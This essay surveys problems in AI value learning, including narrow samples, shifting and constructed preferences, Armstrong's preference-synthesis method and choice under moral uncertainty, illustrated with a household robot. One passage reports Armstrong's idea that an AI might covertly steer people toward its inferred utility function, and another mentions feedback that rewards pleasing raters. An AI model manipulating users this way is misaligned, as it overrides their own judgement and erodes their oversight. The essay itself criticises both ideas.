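In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had drawn conclusions about human nature from an unusual minority. They cited Jeffrey Arnett's count of studies in six leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007. About 96% of the samples came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. When Arnett and two colleagues repeated the count for 2014 to 2018, the American share had fallen to about 60%, mostly because of more research in other English-speaking countries and western Europe. They estimated that the journals still neglected 89% of the world's population.

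Studying a narrow sample does little harm if people elsewhere are similar. The second Many Labs project found that results varied little from place to place, but many of its participants were students or people recruited online, so the groups were fairly similar. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) found larger differences when they asked people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, to judge harmful acts. Whether someone had caused the harm on purpose greatly affected people's judgments in Los Angeles but made little difference on Yasawa Island in Fiji.

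An account built on narrow samples leaves out people elsewhere. Repeating the original studies with more people of the same kind would not close this gap, and neither would testing for measurement invariance, which compares only groups that researchers have already surveyed. The account can still supply a starting estimate for people outside the samples, if a few observations are enough to change it. It can also supply a vocabulary that people can add to, and a check that prompts a question. But a designer should not use it to define the target for those people or to model their behaviour.

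### Values that change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that values differ between generations and change over a person's life. For example, adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older people care more about close relationships.

People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults, asking some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. People reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger expected over the next. Faulty memories could explain part of the difference. If the finding is right, though, the woman with the household robot will be too confident when she tells it what she will want at seventy.

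Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably influence such changes. The experimental evidence is mixed:

- Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. They tended to write in favour of that side, and their answers to a later survey had moved towards it too.
- Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 American election. They found no significant effect on users' political attitudes.

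Both studies measured opinions, which probably change more easily than deeply held values. Neither covers what happens when someone spends years with an assistant that knows them well.

Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem, in which designers judge a system by how it influences a person's preferences over time. They want people to endorse, on reflection, how their preferences develop, and they want limits on manipulation. This addresses the danger that a system will make people easier to please, but designers would still need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones.

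Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why that standard is hard to find. When the woman changes her mind because she learns a fact, her new preferences are better informed than her old ones. Comparing how well informed her preferences are does not help if her values simply drift, if she takes up an art form in order to learn to love it, or if she adapts to an oppressive home. Combining the preferences of her past, present and future selves would still require deciding how much each counts.

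Because human values change, designers cannot rely on a fixed target or on a behaviour model that they fit once and never revise. Aliman and Kester suggest that society regularly update the goals it gives AI systems, much as it holds elections. But these updates could reward a system that had influenced the people who choose the goals. Developers would have to measure that influence separately, for instance by comparing the system's users with similar people who do not use it.

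### Preferences that people construct when asked

Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years, but radiation carried no immediate risk. Some participants read that 90 of every 100 surgery patients live through the operation and its aftermath, and others read that 10 of every 100 die. Radiation was the choice of 18% of participants when the outcomes were described as survival, and 44% when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

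The form of a question can reverse a person's ranking. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), people often chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but set a higher price on the second bet. A robot that asked these people to choose would learn the opposite ranking from one that asked them for prices.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. Choosing an option may also make people like it more, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand. The woman does not want her house to burn down, however the robot words the question. But if she has never thought about whether her sister should have a key, asking her may help create the answer that the robot records.

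Because of this gap, designers can't define the target as the answer to a single question. They also can't use behaviour models that treat answers as a stored value plus random error, because the errors depend on the wording. A psychological account still helps predict which wordings will sway people. The robot could ask the woman about the key twice, a week apart and in different words. If her answers conflict, it should treat the matter as undecided.

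### Situations nobody has faced

People may one day have to decide whether to live for centuries or copy their minds onto computers. Nobody has done either, so researchers have no evidence of how people would value the results afterwards.

People can misjudge how they would react even to situations that others have already faced. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001) asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions. Most said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then staged such interviews with other women who believed they were applying for a job, and all of them answered every question. These women may have disliked the questions as much as the first group expected to, so the result concerns behaviour more than values. But it is a good reason not to rely on what people say they would do in a world they have never seen.

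Ordinary concepts can also become unclear when the features people associate with them no longer occur together. Armstrong gives the example of "natural" products, which people associate with health, tradition and low pollution. If a future food is healthy and clean but comes from a laboratory, a learner has to work out which of these associations matters to the person. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations and slightly penalise the situations themselves, so that a system would avoid them unless it had a good reason not to.

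No account can yet provide a reliable behaviour model or target for these cases. Starting estimates are also doubtful, because accounts that agree about daily life may disagree completely about copied minds. Checking plans against the accounts is still useful for ruling plans out. A system should stop if its plan conflicts with nearly every account, but it should not treat the absence of a conflict as permission.

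### Dividing values into parts

If no account covers everything, a designer could use different sciences for different parts of human values. Sarma and Hay informally divide values into three parts: the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history.

Sarma and Hay hope that many conflicts between people will turn out to be less deep than they look. In their example, one friend wants Indian food for dinner and another wants Italian. The first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, so Thai food would suit both. They suggest that a very capable AI might find similar solutions to conflicts between cultures. The dinner example works because the two underlying wants are compatible. If two sisters each want their grandmother's only ring, understanding their reasons may not produce a solution.

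Sarma and Hay describe a human-compatible AI as one that combines mammalian values with AI cognition. They say the cultural part of human values may or may not develop again in such a system. Some customs arose from scarcity, for instance, and could lose their purpose if AI made food and energy plentiful. But a custom can matter to people after its original purpose is gone. A woman who cooks her mother's recipes may value them even though her mother invented them to save money.

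In a later paper, Sarma and colleagues offered a different division as one possibility among several:

| Part | Sarma and Hay | Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mammalian values | Reward systems that all mammals share |
| Second | Human cognition | Reward systems that people have elaborated, as in storytelling and gift giving |
| Third | Social and cultural history | The results of human deliberation, including culture |

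The choice between these accounts of gift giving affects what a learner assumes at the start. If gift giving has its own inborn reward, the learner should expect to find it almost everywhere. If it is a cultural product, the learner should wait to see whether a particular society practises it.

Both divisions also depend on the parts being separable. Sarma and Hay roughly match emotion to older brain regions and cognition to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Aliman and Kester reject this. They draw on the theory of constructed emotion, which Barrett also defends, and hold that the brain builds every moral judgement from bodily sensations, the surroundings and past experience. If they are right, an engineer cannot replace human cognition with AI cognition and expect the values to stay the same. The three parts are still a useful list of places to look for evidence.

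### Combining many small preferences

Armstrong's research agenda, which he published in 2019, aims to turn a person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), it leaves most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining them. The method has five main steps:

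1. Identify the person's *partial preferences*. These are comparisons in the person's own mental model that vary one thing at a time, such as being rich instead of poor. To bring them out, the system asks short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change how the person thinks.
2. Give each one a weight according to how strongly the person feels it.
3. Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations.
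4. Let the person's preferences about preferences raise or lower these weights.
5. Add the weighted preferences together.

Suppose the woman's desire for cake has a weight of 3 and her desire for a good night's sleep a weight of 2. She also wishes she were less tempted by cake. If that wish halves the first weight to 1.5, her desire for sleep is stronger. If it reduces the weight by only a fifth, to 2.4, her desire for cake is still stronger. In Armstrong's method, a weak wish about one's own desires need not override a strong desire. The result depends on how the designer converts the strength of the wish into a change in weight, and observing the woman does not determine that conversion.

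Armstrong accepts that the method leaves many such choices open. He wants an adequate result, and hopes that any reasonable set of choices would avoid disaster. For example, an AI might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people strongly prefer some company, so the combined function should rank this outcome very low. The argument is convincing for disasters that almost anyone would recognise in advance. It is less reassuring about a cruel person's preferences, since Armstrong says that an evil person's utility function would reflect that evil. The agenda also leaves open how to combine different people's functions.

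People may also reject any machine's claim to know what they really prefer. Armstrong suggested that if the function seemed safe enough, people might want the AI to steer them subtly towards it. One reader replied that people who discovered the steering would trust the AI less and rebel more. Steering would also destroy evidence, because a person's objections are one of the few signs that the function is wrong.

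*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences, and suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. A toy model can expose faults in how preferences are combined, but it cannot test the first step, finding a person's preferences in their mind, because the inventor of an agent decides what its preferences are.

### Turchin's objection

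Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks from advanced AI, objects that the values a learner finds depend on the theory of mind its designers choose. Armstrong's approach assumes a mind made of mental models with partial preferences. A follower of Freud would divide the same mind into three competing parts and might extract different values from it. Each theory can be internally consistent, so consistency does not show which one is right. Turchin wants designers to treat the theory of mind as a separate input and to support it with psychological evidence.

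He goes further and argues that human values are useful descriptions, not real objects. He compares them to a mountain with several summits, which one observer might count as one mountain and another as three. As evidence that values predict behaviour poorly, he cites an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) with trainee priests. On the way to give a talk, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry.

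These percentages represent five of eight students and one of ten. Students who hurried past may have cared about both the man and the people waiting for them, in which case the experiment shows a conflict between values. Turchin also relies on the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the study's archives that the organisers had told the guards how to behave, so the experiment is poor evidence for the claim.

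Turchin also cites the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who concluded that a person's traits or past behaviour correlate at no more than about 0.3 with what that person does in one new situation. This makes a single act hard to predict, but patterns become clearer over many acts. If any two of a person's acts correlated at only 0.15, the totals for two separate sets of twenty acts would still correlate at about 0.78. A value learner can therefore find stable tendencies even if it cannot predict what the woman will do on a given evening.

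Turchin's narrower objection is harder to answer. Armstrong replied by asking whether either theory would lead to a dramatically wrong result. Probably neither would for most household decisions, but one could for a decision about copying minds. A designer can check how much the choice of theory matters in a particular case by running the learner with several theories and comparing the resulting actions.

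### Choosing when accounts disagree

Suppose the robot finds a box of old clothes while the woman is at work, and could give it to a charity that is collecting that afternoon. The designers have given the robot three accounts of human values. They have also given it a *credence* for each one, meaning the probability that the account is right about this decision. Leaving the box alone scores 0. With invented numbers, the scores for giving it away are:

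| What she values, according to the account | Credence | Score | Credence × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, and she never wears the clothes | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Her ranked goals, which include tidiness and generosity | 0.3 | +1 | +0.3 |
| Her ties to particular people, and the clothes were her mother's | 0.2 | −10 | −2.0 |
| Average | | | −0.7 |

Giving the clothes away is good according to accounts that together have 80% of the credence, but its average value, weighted by credence, is negative. A robot that followed the majority would ignore how much larger the possible loss is than the possible gain.

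The robot could instead message the woman to ask what the clothes mean to her. Suppose her answer reveals which account is right, and interrupting her has a value of −0.2. The robot will then give the clothes away in the first two cases, which contribute 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3, and keep them in the third, which contributes 0. Asking is worth 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, compared with 0 for leaving the box alone.

If the robot cannot reach her, it may be able to move the box to a storage room. Suppose this scores +1, +0.5 and −0.5 on the three accounts. The average is 0.55, which is better than leaving the box where it is, and she can still get the clothes back.

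These calculations assume that a point means the same thing in every account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found ways to represent the strength of preferences on an interval scale. The size of a unit on such a scale is a convention, as it is for temperature. A designer can therefore multiply all of one account's scores by ten without changing what that account recommends, but this changes the average across accounts. In the example, if the third score is −6 instead of −10, the average rises to +0.1, and giving the clothes away becomes better than leaving the box alone.

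Some philosophers suggest rescaling the accounts so that none can dominate by using large numbers. If the designer makes the gap between the two original options equal to 1 in every account, the average becomes 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, which again favours giving the clothes away over leaving the box alone. But this discards the information that the loss is a disaster on the third account. Rescaling across a much wider range of outcomes, from a lost sock to a lost child, would preserve more of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a parliament in which each account has delegates in proportion to its credence and they bargain over decisions. Delegates for the third account could give way on small matters in return for keeping the clothes, although the designer would have to write the bargaining rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even one person's values always fit on a common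 scale. Where there is no common scale, they would have an assistant help the person choose without pretending to know which option is best.

The example also assumes that one of the three accounts is right. Suppose that with probability q none of them is, because the clothes belong to the woman's sister, who left them there for safekeeping. Giving them away then scores −20. If the woman has forgotten this and her answer still favours giving them away 80% of the time, asking is worth

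1.3(1 − q) − 16q − 0.2

This is 1.1 when q is 0, but falls below zero once q passes about 6%. Above that level, the robot should store the box, or ask who owns the clothes before asking what the clothes mean. A system that assigns all its credence to the accounts it has cannot calculate this risk. Designers could reserve some credence for "none of these" and require stronger evidence before the system does anything irreversible.

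Finally, the woman may not answer truthfully. If the clothes do matter to her, there is a chance m that she will be embarrassed and tell the robot to get rid of them. A robot that always obeys her answer gains 1.1 − 2m from asking, so asking is worse than leaving the box alone if m is above 0.55. If the robot knows m, it can discount an unreliable answer and will lose no more than the 0.2 lost by interrupting her. The danger is greatest when the robot trusts her answer more than it should. She may also answer differently depending on whether it asks "Shall I clear out that old box?" or "Do you want to keep your mother's clothes?"

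### Approaches that rely less on a science of values

Designers can avoid some of these problems by relying less on any theory of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with norms for its role instead of with a person's preferences. A general assistant that followed such norms would admit when it is unsure what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, allow the user's values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf.

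A norm against giving away people's possessions without permission would protect the mother's clothes, whichever of the three accounts is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate such norms, because people with different values can often agree on how a system should behave. The agreed norms need not follow the majority's wishes. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the norm could give authors a veto.

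This approach still assumes that people can reach agreement and that the agreement is fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. The assistant also has to learn what each user wants, and a rule against manipulation requires some theory of how people's preferences normally change. However, less depends on the theory, because the norms still limit what the assistant can do to the woman even if the theory is wrong about her.

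Written principles, which developers already use to train chatbots, make the designers' choices easier to inspect and criticise. Designers who rely on them assume that people who read the same words will understand them in roughly the same way. A principle such as "treat harmful acts according to how serious they are" would have different results in Los Angeles and on Yasawa Island, because people in the two places disagree about how much intentions matter. Designers also have to foresee the situations in which a system will apply their principles, or trust its judgement in the rest.

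Training can bring back assumptions that the principles leave out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this method combines ideas from economics, psychology, control theory and machine learning, each with its own assumptions about what a preference is. Developers who use human feedback to teach a model their principles should check whether the feedback rewards following the principles or merely pleasing the person who gives it.

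Continued human correction requires the least advance knowledge of values. People watch what the system does, stop it when it goes wrong and change its instructions. This can work even for values that no account includes, such as an objection that the woman discovers only when she sees the box by the door. But correction assumes that she notices mistakes in time, feels able to object, and has not already changed her standards under the system's influence. Someone whose family taught her to ignore her own comfort may never correct a robot that also ignores it.

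People also miss errors when they trust a machine. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and other users, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. A developer that relies on human correction should therefore measure how well it works, for instance by planting harmless mistakes and counting how many of them people catch. If the woman does not notice when the robot buys the wrong soup, her silence about its other decisions is weak evidence that she approves of them.
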